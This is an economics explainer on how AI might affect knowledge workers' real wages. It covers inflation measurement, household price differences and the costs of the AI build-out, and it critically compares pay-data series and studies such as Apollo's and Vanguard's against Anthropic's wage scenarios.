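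Baumol's effect also depends on people continuing to do the in-person work. *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes a later stage in which robots replace physical labor too, and labor stops being the economy's main bottleneck. In-person services would then get cheaper, but Anthropic's scenarios stop before that point.

### Inflation rates that differ by household

Households faced different inflation rates long before AI. The economist Xavier Jaravel found that prices of American retail products rose about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones from 2004 to 2015. He attributes this to companies introducing more new products for richer customers, which increased competition for their money. Over three and a half years, that gap adds up to 2.3 percent, nearly four times the 0.6 percent in the example above. The study covers only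 the kinds of goods sold in supermarkets and similar shops, so its result can't simply be applied to a household's whole budget.

Official figures show a smaller gap, partly because the groups they compare overlap so much. In the year to May 2026, the CPI-W, which covers wage earners and clerical workers, rose 4.4 percent and the broader CPI-U rose 4.2 percent, according to a copy of the government's release, *Fed Prime Rate Inflation Consumer Price Index CPI MAY 2026* (2026). Neither index separates rich households from poor ones. At the Fed's July meeting, some officials noted that inflation was eroding real incomes, especially for low- and moderate-income households.

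Highly paid knowledge workers may therefore have had somewhat lower inflation than average in the past. AI could reverse that advantage, because high earners are more likely to pay for cleaners, nannies and restaurant meals, which Baumol's effect makes more expensive.

### How statisticians adjust for better products

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the CPI, tries to track the price of the same item from month to month. When a shop replaces an item with a different one, the Bureau has to decide how much of any price difference reflects a better product. For some electronic goods it uses hedonic adjustment, estimating from the prices of many product models how much each feature adds.

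In June 2026, for example, Apple raised the price of a top-line MacBook from $1,699 to $1,999, according to the Associated Press article *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026). If the computer is unchanged, its price has risen 17.7 percent. If Apple had added storage worth $100 to buyers, the quality-adjusted price would be $1,899, and the rise would be 11.8 percent.

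AI subscriptions are harder to adjust for quality. A company can replace the model behind a $20 monthly plan with a much better one and still charge $20, and the price index won't change unless statisticians adjust for the improvement. The old and new versions may never be on sale at the same time at different prices, and there is no agreed way to price an improvement such as writing better code.

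For paid plans, even a large error barely affects real wages. Suppose a household spends $80,000 a year, including $240 on an AI subscription, and the new model is worth 50 percent more to it than the old one. The subscription's quality-adjusted price has fallen by a third, but the subscription is only 0.3 percent of the budget, so the household's cost of living falls by 0.1 percent. A subscription that an employer buys for its staff isn't consumer spending, so it can affect the CPI only through the prices the employer charges.

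New products also cause errors across the whole index. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin told the US Senate that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with 0.6 points due to new and better products. Statisticians have since improved their methods. Even if the 0.6-point error still applied, correcting for it would raise real wage growth by about 2 percent by 2030 with or without AI. Only the extra error that AI causes changes the gap between a scenario and the no-AI path.

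### What free AI is worth

Free products don't enter the CPI because the Bureau weights each item by what households spend on it. Korinek and colleagues likewise put no value on the AI that people use at home, most of which lies outside GDP. Someone who uses a free chatbot to plan meals, check a lease or teach a child fractions therefore benefits in a way that neither the index nor the model includes.

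Economists estimate such gains by asking people what they would have to be paid to go without the product. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI and found an average of about $98 a month among American users, or about $97 billion for all of them in 2024. That is about $1,176 a year per user, or 1.2 percent of pay for a knowledge worker earning $100,000. Counting it would turn the 0.3 percent shortfall in the substantial scenario into a small gain.

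It would make much less difference to the other comparisons. Many people already had these tools in mid-2026, so only the increase in the tools' value since then counts toward a raise between 2026 and 2030. In the extreme scenario, the same worker earns about $12,200 a year less than without AI, so free tools would have to be worth more than $1,000 a month to her to offset that.

These valuations are a poor measure of income. In an earlier study with Felix Eggers, the same two economists found that the median American would want about $17,500 a year to give up search engines and about $8,400 to give up email. Few people would accept a pay cut of nearly $26,000 to keep both. The answers measure how much people would miss something they depend on, and they can't be added up like wages.

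People can't spend the value they get from free AI. If a worker's rent is $2,000 a month and rises 3 percent a year, it will be about $2,220 by the start of 2030. A free chatbot that she values at $98 a month gives her none of the extra $220 she needs. Free AI helps her pay the rent only when it replaces something she used to buy, such as the services of a tax preparer who charged $300. She then has $300 more to spend, but adjusting her wage by the CPI will leave out most of the saving.

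### The cost of building AI

For now, AI's clearest effect on household prices is to raise some of them. Data centers and laptops need the same kinds of memory chip, and chip factories can't expand quickly. Rugaber reports that economists at JPMorgan Chase estimate that some memory chips will cost up to five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024. Data centers are also taking a growing share of new electrical capacity, and electricity bills are rising.

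By the autumn these increases were visible in consumer prices. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that computer prices rose at that rate over the three months to October, or about 5.7 percent in total. Computer prices had previously been falling for decades. Electricity prices rose 0.9 percent in October alone, and smartphone prices had a record increase.

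These items are a small part of most budgets, but not an equally small part. The budgets and price rises here are made up:

| | Household spending $80,000 | Household spending $35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, up 10% | $1,800 → $1,980 | $1,500 → $1,650 |
| Computers and phones, up 20% | $700 → $840 | $400 → $480 |
| Extra cost | $320 | $230 |
| Rise in the cost of living | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The smaller budget takes the larger percentage hit, because poorer households can't cut their electricity use in proportion to their income.

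Expensive hardware also raises output prices more than consumer prices. Cristina Arellano, an economist quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), notes that technology makes up about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption. If technology prices rose 10 percent relative to everything else, output prices would rise by about 1.5 percent and consumer prices by 0.7 percent. That 0.8-point difference would cancel more than two years of the usual drift, in which the CPI-W rises faster than output prices. The actual effect would be smaller, because the output index leaves out imported chips. If AI hardware later becomes cheap again, the drift will return and may be larger than before.

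### AI and overall inflation

Three years ago, economists mostly expected AI to lower inflation. They usually cited the late 1990s as a precedent. Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* reported that JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli thought higher productivity could bring inflation down in the short run while raising real interest rates. Some Fed officials still expected a productivity boom to reduce inflation at their January 2026 meeting, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*.

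By July their emphasis had changed. PCE inflation had reached 4.1 percent in May, and the Federal Reserve's staff blamed past tariffs, the conflict in the Middle East and demand from the AI build-out. Several committee members thought AI's effect on prices was limited to select categories of consumer goods, while several others thought AI investment was already raising prices generally, or soon would, by adding to total demand. A few said it was too early to tell a shift in relative prices from a lasting rise in inflation. Some still expected productivity gains to lower prices eventually, but disagreed on when.

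The October minutes, quoted in Fortune's *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026), went further. Many officials said that AI demand was raising the prices of technology goods, and several saw the pressure spreading to industries not directly affected by data-center construction. Prices rose 0.4 percent that month, after 0.6 percent in September (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2026). The government couldn't publish a yearly rate because a shutdown had prevented it from releasing data for October 2025. *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist, put the yearly rate at about 4 percent.

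Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, gave a speech on AI and growth in November without mentioning inflation. He had earlier argued that AI would let the economy grow faster without pushing up prices (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). His colleagues have better evidence about AI's current effect. The Minneapolis Fed's August article concludes that AI is moderately heating the economy and that it may lower inflation, though this is not yet evident. Warsh could still be right about the late 2020s, because companies pay for data centers before they get the productivity gains. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, expects the upward pressure on prices to last another 12 to 24 months (Marketplace, 2026, *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem*).

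None of these officials or economists gave a figure for how much AI adds to overall inflation. The war and the tariffs would have raised prices even without AI. Fed staff forecast in July that inflation would be back to about 2 percent in 2028, so a reader converting a projection to 2030 shouldn't assume 4 percent throughout.

Even a temporary rise in inflation could reduce real pay by more than AI does in the substantial scenario. Suppose the build-out adds half a point a year to inflation for two years, which leaves prices 1 percent higher. If raises responded as weakly as they did in 2021–23, people who stayed in their jobs would lose about 0.7 percent of their real pay until raises caught up, more than twice the 0.3 percent they lose to AI in the model. If AI later pushed inflation below what employers expected, the same slow response would benefit workers.

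Real wages leave out some costs of the Fed's response. The Fed raised interest rates in September, and most of its officials expected to raise them again. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients that the Fed has little influence over AI demand, and that it could offset the resulting price pressure only by causing near-recession in the parts of the economy that respond to interest rates. Those include mortgages, car loans and credit cards. The CPI doesn't count interest payments, so a knowledge worker who pays more credit card interest will have less money to spend even if her real wage hasn't changed by any official index.

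## Checking a projection against pay data

Employers have had generative AI since late 2022, so there are now several years of pay records to compare with the projections. But the records come in several series, and one can rise in the same year that another falls. Anyone who picks the wrong series may mistake a change in the mix of jobs for an effect of AI, or miss a real effect.

### What each series measures

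The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes average hourly earnings every month, dividing what private employers pay out by the hours their staff work. This average moves when the mix of jobs changes. The quarterly Employment Cost Index (ECI) tracks pay in the same jobs and holds the weight of each kind of job fixed, so a hiring boom in restaurants doesn't pull it down. The ECI is therefore better for judging whether people are getting raises.

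An average can also rise because of a few very large paychecks. Suppose five people earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $90,000 and $260,000, for an average of $100,000. If the best-paid person gets a 30 percent raise, the average goes up by 15.6 percent, but the median is still $60,000. AI companies pay some researchers enormous sums, so the median is a safer guide to ordinary knowledge workers' pay.

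Rising benefit costs can hide a flat salary in the same way. If an employer pays $100,000 in salary and $40,000 in benefits, and salary rises 2 percent while the cost of benefits rises 6 percent, total compensation rises 3.1 percent. The Employment Cost Index has a version that includes benefits, which is closer to the wage in Anthropic's model, and a version that excludes them, which is closer to what workers see on a payslip.

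The last choice is whether to track the pay of people who stay in a job or of people who start one. Employers rarely cut the base pay of their current staff, so weaker demand for knowledge workers should first lower what companies offer new hires. Most people in any series of average pay have stayed in their jobs, so the average could hold steady for a year or two while starting pay fell.

### When the average moves but nobody's pay does

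Suppose an economy has 50 knowledge workers earning $50 an hour and 50 restaurant and care workers earning $20. Five knowledge jobs disappear and five restaurant jobs open.

| | Before | After | After, with a 3% raise for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers | 50 at $50.00 | 45 at $50.00 | 45 at $51.50 |
| Restaurant and care workers | 50 at $20.00 | 55 at $20.00 | 55 at $20.60 |
| Average hourly pay | $35.00 | $33.50 | $34.51 |
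| Change in the average | | −4.3% | −1.4% |
| Change in an index with a fixed mix of jobs | | 0% | +3.0% |

In the last column, average pay fell even though everyone got a raise. Something similar is happening in the United States. 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) ("AI hasn't taken your job yet, but it is already hitting your wallet"), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, reports that technology and professional firms are laying people off while hotels, restaurants and health care add most of the new jobs.

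Within an occupation, a change in the mix of workers can instead push average pay up. Suppose a company has 10 junior programmers earning $80,000 each and 90 senior ones earning $130,000 each. If it stops replacing juniors who leave and their number falls by 19 percent, average pay rises by 0.7 percent even though no programmer got a raise. That increase is more than twice the 0.3 percent gap between knowledge workers' pay and its no-AI path in Anthropic's substantial scenario.

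A change in record-keeping can also distort pay data. Many studies of pay use the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero explain in *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) that until March 2023 the Census Bureau capped recorded weekly earnings at $2,884.61, or $150,000 a year. In April 2023 it began recording people above the limit at the average for the top 3 percent of earners. About 11.5 percent of people in the occupations most exposed to AI earn too much for the survey to record exactly, compared with 0.7 percent in the least exposed ones.

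Suppose the new recorded value is $4,000 a week, and people below the limit average $1,500 in the exposed group and $900 in the other. Recorded average pay then rises 7.7 percent in the exposed group and 0.9 percent in the other, although nobody's actual pay has changed. Because the rise comes a few months after the release of ChatGPT, anyone who uses this survey without a correction could easily conclude that AI had raised exposed workers' pay.

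### The latest readings

凤凰网科技 reports that real wages and salaries in the United States, measured by the Employment Cost Index, fell 0.4 percent in the year to June 2026. In the second quarter, workers' share of nonfarm business output was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* reported that wage growth after inflation was zero and that workers were quitting at about the same rate as in the mid-2010s, so fewer were moving to better-paid jobs.

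In Anthropic's no-AI path, real wages grow by 1.67 percent a year, so the actual figure for the year was about two points lower. Little of that gap can be due to AI, because tariffs and an energy shock were pushing up prices faster than pay. The ECI's fixed mix of jobs also explains part of it. Nominal wages had risen unusually fast during the labor shortages after the pandemic, so slower growth is partly a return to the earlier pace.

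The labor share has been falling for decades. Some researchers blame automation and think AI may speed up the fall, but one low quarter doesn't show whether AI is adding to the older trend. The 52.8 percent level also isn't comparable with the 60 percent in Anthropic's model, which covers the whole economy, so only the changes are comparable.

### Deciding which jobs are exposed to AI

National pay figures can't show how AI has affected wages, because we can't observe what wages would have been without it. Most researchers therefore compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, and their results depend on how they measure exposure.

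Some measures estimate what AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in an official list of occupations. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Felten, Raj and Seamans linked ten uses of AI to 52 human abilities and scored each job by the abilities it requires. They built their index before ChatGPT came out, so they can't have fitted it to later events. The index doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them.

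Other measures are based on how people use AI. Anthropic's exposure scores, which also set the starting point of its scenarios, count only tasks for which people use Claude at work. By the first kind of measure, AI could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude's use covers only 33 percent. A language model could authorize a drug refill, for example, but Anthropic hasn't seen anyone use Claude for it.

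These differences change which workers count as exposed. Computer programmers score highest on Anthropic's measure, at 75 percent, but software developers score only 29 percent, though most people would call the two the same job. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that the Felten and Eloundou scores have a correlation of 0.85 with each other (1 would be perfect agreement), but only 0.55 and 0.65 with Anthropic's.

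Exposed workers were also better paid to begin with. Just before ChatGPT came out, people in the most exposed quarter of jobs earned 47 percent more than people in jobs with no exposure, according to Anthropic. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) also find, in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, that exposure predicts slightly higher wages. These findings describe who uses AI and aren't evidence that AI raised anyone's pay. To test that, researchers have to compare pay growth before and after ChatGPT's release. Even then, most such studies can't separate AI's effect from everything else that affected the same jobs, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*.

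### Why inflation can't create a gap between occupations

Many of these studies report "real" wage gaps, which sounds as if inflation had something to do with them. But when researchers compare two groups over the same months and use one price index for both, inflation cancels out. If P is the price level, then

(wage of group A ÷ P) ÷ (wage of group B ÷ P) = wage of group A ÷ wage of group B

For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in February 2026 that nominal average weekly pay had risen between fall 2022 and its latest data by 7.5 percent nationwide, 8.5 percent in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI and 16.7 percent in computer systems design. The next table converts these figures to real terms, assuming prices rose by either 9 or 8 percent, close to the increases in the CPI-U and the PCE index over those years.

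| Change in average weekly pay | Nominal | Real, prices up 9% | Real, prices up 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | +7.5% | −1.4% | −0.5% |
| Most exposed tenth of industries | +8.5% | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| Computer systems design | +16.7% | +7.1% | +8.1% |
| Most exposed tenth, relative to nationwide | +0.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| Computer systems design, relative to nationwide | +8.6% | +8.6% | +8.6% |

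The choice of index decides whether pay in the most exposed industries went up or down. It has no effect on how that pay compares with everyone else's, even if the index is badly wrong, because the same error affects both groups. (Subtracting the percentages instead of dividing gives a slightly smaller gap after inflation, 8.4 points instead of 9.2 for computer systems design, only because both changes have been divided by 1.09.)

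Researchers who use regressions get the same result automatically. They usually work with the logarithm of the wage, so deflating subtracts the same number from every occupation's log wage in a given year. They also include a separate term for each year, which absorbs anything common to all occupations, including that number. A price index therefore can't have produced a pay gap between programmers and plumbers.

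Inflation does matter when the two sides of a comparison have different prices, such as when a researcher compares an occupation's raises in 2015–19 with its raises in 2023–25, uses separate price indexes for rich and poor households, or compares pay in two countries. It also matters for the most common question, whether people can buy more than before.

### Apollo's finding

The study behind the 2026 headlines that AI is cutting wages came from Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that says it may hold positions related to its analyses. In it, Edlich and Slok used official pay and employment figures from 2015 to 2025 for the 321 occupations they could match to Anthropic's exposure scores. They called an occupation highly exposed if its score was at least 0.5, meaning people use Claude for at least half of the work. Only 11 occupations qualified, among them programmers, customer service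 representatives, data entry keyers and financial analysts. Together, they employ about 5.8 million people, or 3.7 percent of the workforce.

Edlich and Slok use difference-in-differences, which compares the pay gap between exposed and other occupations before 2023 with the gap from 2023 on and attributes the change to AI. They found that real pay in the exposed occupations fell 6.7 percent relative to the others. They also estimated a 6.4 percent fall in employment, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of 11 percent. They conclude that companies are taking AI's productivity gains by holding down wages without cutting staff, but the data are also consistent with large job losses.

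The gap is the same in nominal and real terms. Edlich and Slok note that nominal pay rose in almost every occupation. Deflating by the CPI-U turns some of those raises into losses. They report wages in 1982–84 dollars, so the average wage for 2024 in their table is $24,866, or about $78,000 in 2024 dollars.

The size of the gap depends heavily on where they draw the line:

| Score needed to count as highly exposed | Occupations | Pay gap |
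|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 35 | −1.9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | −6.7% |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.7%, not statistically significant |

Edlich and Slok call the result robust and write that the main estimate lies between the other two, but that estimate is more than three times as large as either. If AI were holding down pay, the gap should grow steadily as the definition gets stricter.

Their list of individual occupations also casts doubt on the 6.7 percent. From 2022 to 2024, real pay changed by an average of −0.9 percent in the 11 exposed occupations and +0.4 percent in the others, a gap of only 1.3 points. Most of the 6.7 percent must therefore come from 2025 or from differences that had already opened before 2023, when AI can't have been the cause. The regression also gives every occupation equal weight. Nearly half of the highly exposed workers are customer service representatives, whose real pay rose by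 2.6 percent. Weighted by the number of workers, real pay in the 11 occupations rose by about 0.8 percent over those two years.

Edlich and Slok's estimate for blue-collar occupations doesn't fit their stated method. None of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar, so there was no exposed group to compare. The estimate would make sense if they had used the exposure score, from 0 to 1, instead of the cut-off. That would also explain why the main result is so far from the results with cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6. If so, 6.7 percent is the gap between a job in which people use AI for nothing and one in which they use it for everything. The 11 occupations average 0.63, compared with 0.15 for the rest, so their actual gap would be about 3 percent.

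The paper's most dramatic figure, a 24.3 percent shortfall for service workers, is no more reliable. The only service occupation among the 11 is medical transcription, so the estimate depends either on that one small occupation or on jobs where people hardly use AI, such as childcare. Edlich and Slok advise caution about this estimate.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told CNBC, as 凤凰网科技 recounts, that AI could well reduce demand for some jobs and push down their pay, but that the sample is too small for a persuasive conclusion. He added that if AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies can spend the savings elsewhere and raise demand for other workers. Part of the pay gap would then come from those workers' gains. Axios similarly notes that electricians and construction workers, who are in the low-exposure group, are in demand to build data centers.

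A difference-in-differences study would show the same gap whether exposed workers lost 6 percent of their pay or everyone else gained 6 percent. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, knowledge workers' pay in 2030 is 5.9 percent lower relative to everyone else's, which is close to Apollo's number. But their pay is only 0.3 percent below the no-AI path, and the rest of the gap comes from other workers' raises.

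Daron Acemoglu finds Apollo's conclusion plausible as a forecast but doesn't think it has been shown to be true yet. He told CNBC that there is no convincing evidence so far of a significant effect of AI on wages in any industry or group, though he sees growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. Many occupations don't use specialized AI tools much, and he thinks some estimates of displacement may be exaggerated. He expects AI in the United States to eventually lower pay more than it reduces the number of jobs, because workers change jobs often and the safety net is weak.

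Slok changed his mind quickly. In April he still saw AI everywhere except in the macroeconomic data, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*.

### Studies that find no loss

Vanguard, also an investment company, reached the opposite conclusion. It studied about 100 occupations most exposed to AI automation and found that they were "outperforming the rest of the labor market" in job growth and real wage increases, as quoted in Fortune (2025). KEYT, an American television station, reports that real wage growth in these occupations rose from 0.1 percent before the pandemic (2015 to 2019) to 3.8 percent from mid-2023 to mid-2025, while employment growth rose from 1 to 1.7 percent. Axios' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (2025) reports that pay and job growth also increased relative to less exposed occupations.

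The dates may explain much of the disagreement. Vanguard left out 2020 to 2022 because the labor market was unusual, while Apollo included those years in its baseline. Low-paid workers got the fastest raises in 2021 and 2022, so many better-paid office workers fell behind them in pay growth before anyone used ChatGPT at work. Apollo's method counts that loss as part of the gap, while Vanguard starts measuring after it and may have picked up a recovery. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a result is weak evidence about AI if its sign depends on whether those three years are included.

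The best evidence of small effects comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that many workers had adopted the tools and their tasks had changed, but average earnings and hours had not. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who summarize the work, write that the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

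Linking surveys to pay records over time keeps researchers from mistaking differences in who adopts AI for an effect of AI on pay. In a June 2026 survey of American workers that Lichtenberg cites, people who embraced AI earned $81,526 on average and people who resisted it earned $65,645. He attributes the difference to managers and other high earners being more likely to adopt AI. The Danish researchers could see whether users' pay changed after they started using it. They can't easily see an effect that reaches users and non-users alike, such as an employer giving a whole department smaller raises because AI has made its work cheaper. Union agreements also cover most Danish workers, which may slow any change in pay.

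The Dallas Fed also found no relation between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations since the fall of 2022. It did find that the job market had become very tough for new graduates in exposed fields. The 16.7 percent rise in average pay in computer systems design may therefore be partly due to companies hiring fewer beginners, which raises the average.

The kind of AI use may matter more than the amount. Researchers writing in ProMarket separated exposure to AI that helps people from exposure to AI that works alone. Employment rose by about 4 percent and wages rose too where AI needs a person to work with it, but where AI can work alone, employment didn't change significantly and total wages fell slightly. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues find that exposed workers gained on average relative to others, especially where companies do their own AI research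 instead of buying finished products. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) report that AI's positive effect on nominal wage growth became much weaker after language models arrived, and that job-finding and job-switching fell more for exposed workers than for others.

### Young workers and new hires

AI's first effects may not show up in averages for whole occupations, because employers can change whom they hire and the pay they offer new hires more easily than what they already pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026, and finds no widespread job losses. Since November 2022, total employment at these companies has grown by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

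People aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, so employment in the exposed group was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay did not adjust.

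Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and list several reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations were diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP records, which overrepresent big companies, than in national surveys. Anthropic found a weaker version of the pattern in the Current Population Survey, where the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations fell 14 percent from its 2022 level, a barely significant result. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study in which job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT could have caused it.

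Azar and colleagues, by contrast, find an adjustment in pay instead of jobs. The August 2026 version of their paper compares an occupation at the 10th percentile of the exposure ranking with one at the 90th. In the government's employer survey, which counts existing staff as well as new hires, pay in the more exposed occupation fell by 4.9 percent relative to the less exposed one. The relative fall was 8.7 percent for pay in job advertisements and 10.8 percent for the pay of people starting new jobs.

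We would expect that order if employers leave current staff's pay alone and offer newcomers less. If only new hires' pay had fallen, about 45 percent of the workers would need to have been hired at the lower rate to produce the 4.9 percent figure (4.9 ÷ 10.8). That share is high but possible in occupations where people change jobs often.

The finding is harder to reconcile with the ADP records, in which young people's jobs disappeared but base pay didn't change. Some of the difference may come from the data. Azar and colleagues' figures for advertised and starting pay come from Revelio, a company that collects job postings and career records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that employers may post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill, now that AI makes posting easier. ADP's base pay leaves out bonuses, which employers can cut more easily. Companies may also be hiring fewer beginners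 and choosing stronger ones, which would hold up average pay for young staff even if the same person would now get a lower offer.

### Schooling and experience

Levy Yeyati and colleagues look at how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling or experience, rather than at average pay, and whether that changed in exposed occupations after November 2022. They use Current Population Survey pay data for 655,919 people from 2018 to June 2026, and compare the most and least exposed quarters of occupations on the Felten index. When someone's pay is above the survey's limit, they assume only that it is at least that limit, which avoids the false jump in 2023.

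Before ChatGPT, each additional year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 percent more pay in the exposed occupations. That premium has since fallen by 0.55 percentage points relative to the other occupations, or about 7.3 percent of its earlier size. As a result, the pay of someone with a four-year degree fell by about 2.2 percent relative to the pay of a colleague without one. The paper attributes this to AI's ability to supply the kind of knowledge people learn in school.

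The return to experience, meaning the raise from one more year of it, grew for less experienced workers and shrank for more experienced ones. It grew by 0.26 percentage points at three years of experience and shrank by 0.12 points at 25 years, with the switch from growth to decline at about 18 years. The change at 15 years wasn't statistically significant. Adding up the yearly changes, a worker with 18 years of experience gained about 2.8 percent relative to a newcomer in the same occupation, while a worker with 35 years gained less than half a percent. These figures measure changes in the pay gaps between workers, so we can't use them to judge whether any of these workers is better off than before.

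Lower starting pay would make the pay curve steeper at the beginning, so this agrees in direction with Azar and colleagues, though the effect is much smaller than 10.8 percent. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no such change when they pretended the shock had come at the start of the pandemic, and their results held when they let each occupation have its own earlier premium for schooling and experience. But they can't observe ability, so if companies now hire fewer beginners and keep only the best, young workers would seem to earn more from their first years of experience even if the reward for experience hadn't changed for anyone. Their results also show how Denmark's near-zero average could hide real changes, since one group's gains can cancel another's losses.

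### Why these data can't pick a scenario yet

Comparing knowledge workers' pay with other people's pay would be the easiest way to tell the scenarios apart, because inflation cancels out. The labor share can also be measured without a price index. The last row of this table applies the model's percentage falls to the official labor share of 52.8 percent.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
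|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers' pay relative to other workers' pay, compared with no AI | −0.7% | −5.9% | −33.8% |
| Labor share of nonfarm business output | about 52.3% | about 49.4% | about 39.8% |

Nearly all of these differences develop after 2027. In mid-2026, AI does only 1.4 percent of the economy's work in the model, and it makes that work about 42 percent faster. By the wage equation, that raises the average wage by at most half a percent (0.014 × 0.35). None of the studies could detect such a small effect. Even the Danish estimates, the most precise of them, allow for an average effect of up to 1 percent in either direction. Knowledge workers' pay in 2030 differs by only 0.7 percent between the modest and substantial scenarios, so an equally precise study then might still not separate the two.

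The group's pay can also be "flat" even if pay falls in a few occupations. If Apollo's 6.7 percent were correct and entirely due to AI, it would apply to about 6 percent of knowledge workers and lower the group's average pay by about 0.4 percent. That is close to the 0.3 percent in the substantial scenario, but four years earlier. If the true figure is 3 percent, the effect on the average is about 0.2 percent. The scenarios differ in how many more occupations AI will reach by 2030, which we couldn't work out from either number.

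Unemployment figures have the same limit so far. Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among highly exposed workers relative to others, and it has found no significant rise. In the substantial scenario, economy-wide unemployment is only 0.8 points higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, so the method could miss that scenario even if it happened. It would detect the extreme scenario, in which 17.9 percent of knowledge workers are unemployed.

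Relative pay also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. A 5.9 percent gap over three and a half years is about 1.7 percent a year, and the raises of low-paid and better-paid workers differed by more than that in 2021. If office staff got smaller raises than other workers for a year or two starting in 2027, that would fit the substantial scenario, but a shortage of construction workers or a weak software market could also be the cause.

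The detailed occupational figures will arrive late as well. Apollo uses the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, as do Azar and colleagues. According to Empirical Economics of AI's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, each year's edition combines about 1.1 million establishments surveyed over three years. The 2025 edition includes answers from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so it understates any recent change. The May 2030 edition will include answers from late 2027, and the Bureau usually publishes about a year after the reference date.

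The ECI lets a reader follow the gap between knowledge workers and everyone else without waiting for a study, because it has separate quarterly figures for management and professional staff, sales and office staff, and service, construction and production workers. If the substantial scenario is right, that gap should widen through 2028 and 2029 while raises outside knowledge work speed up. If knowledge workers' raises slow down and nobody else's speed up, the cause is probably something the scenario leaves out.
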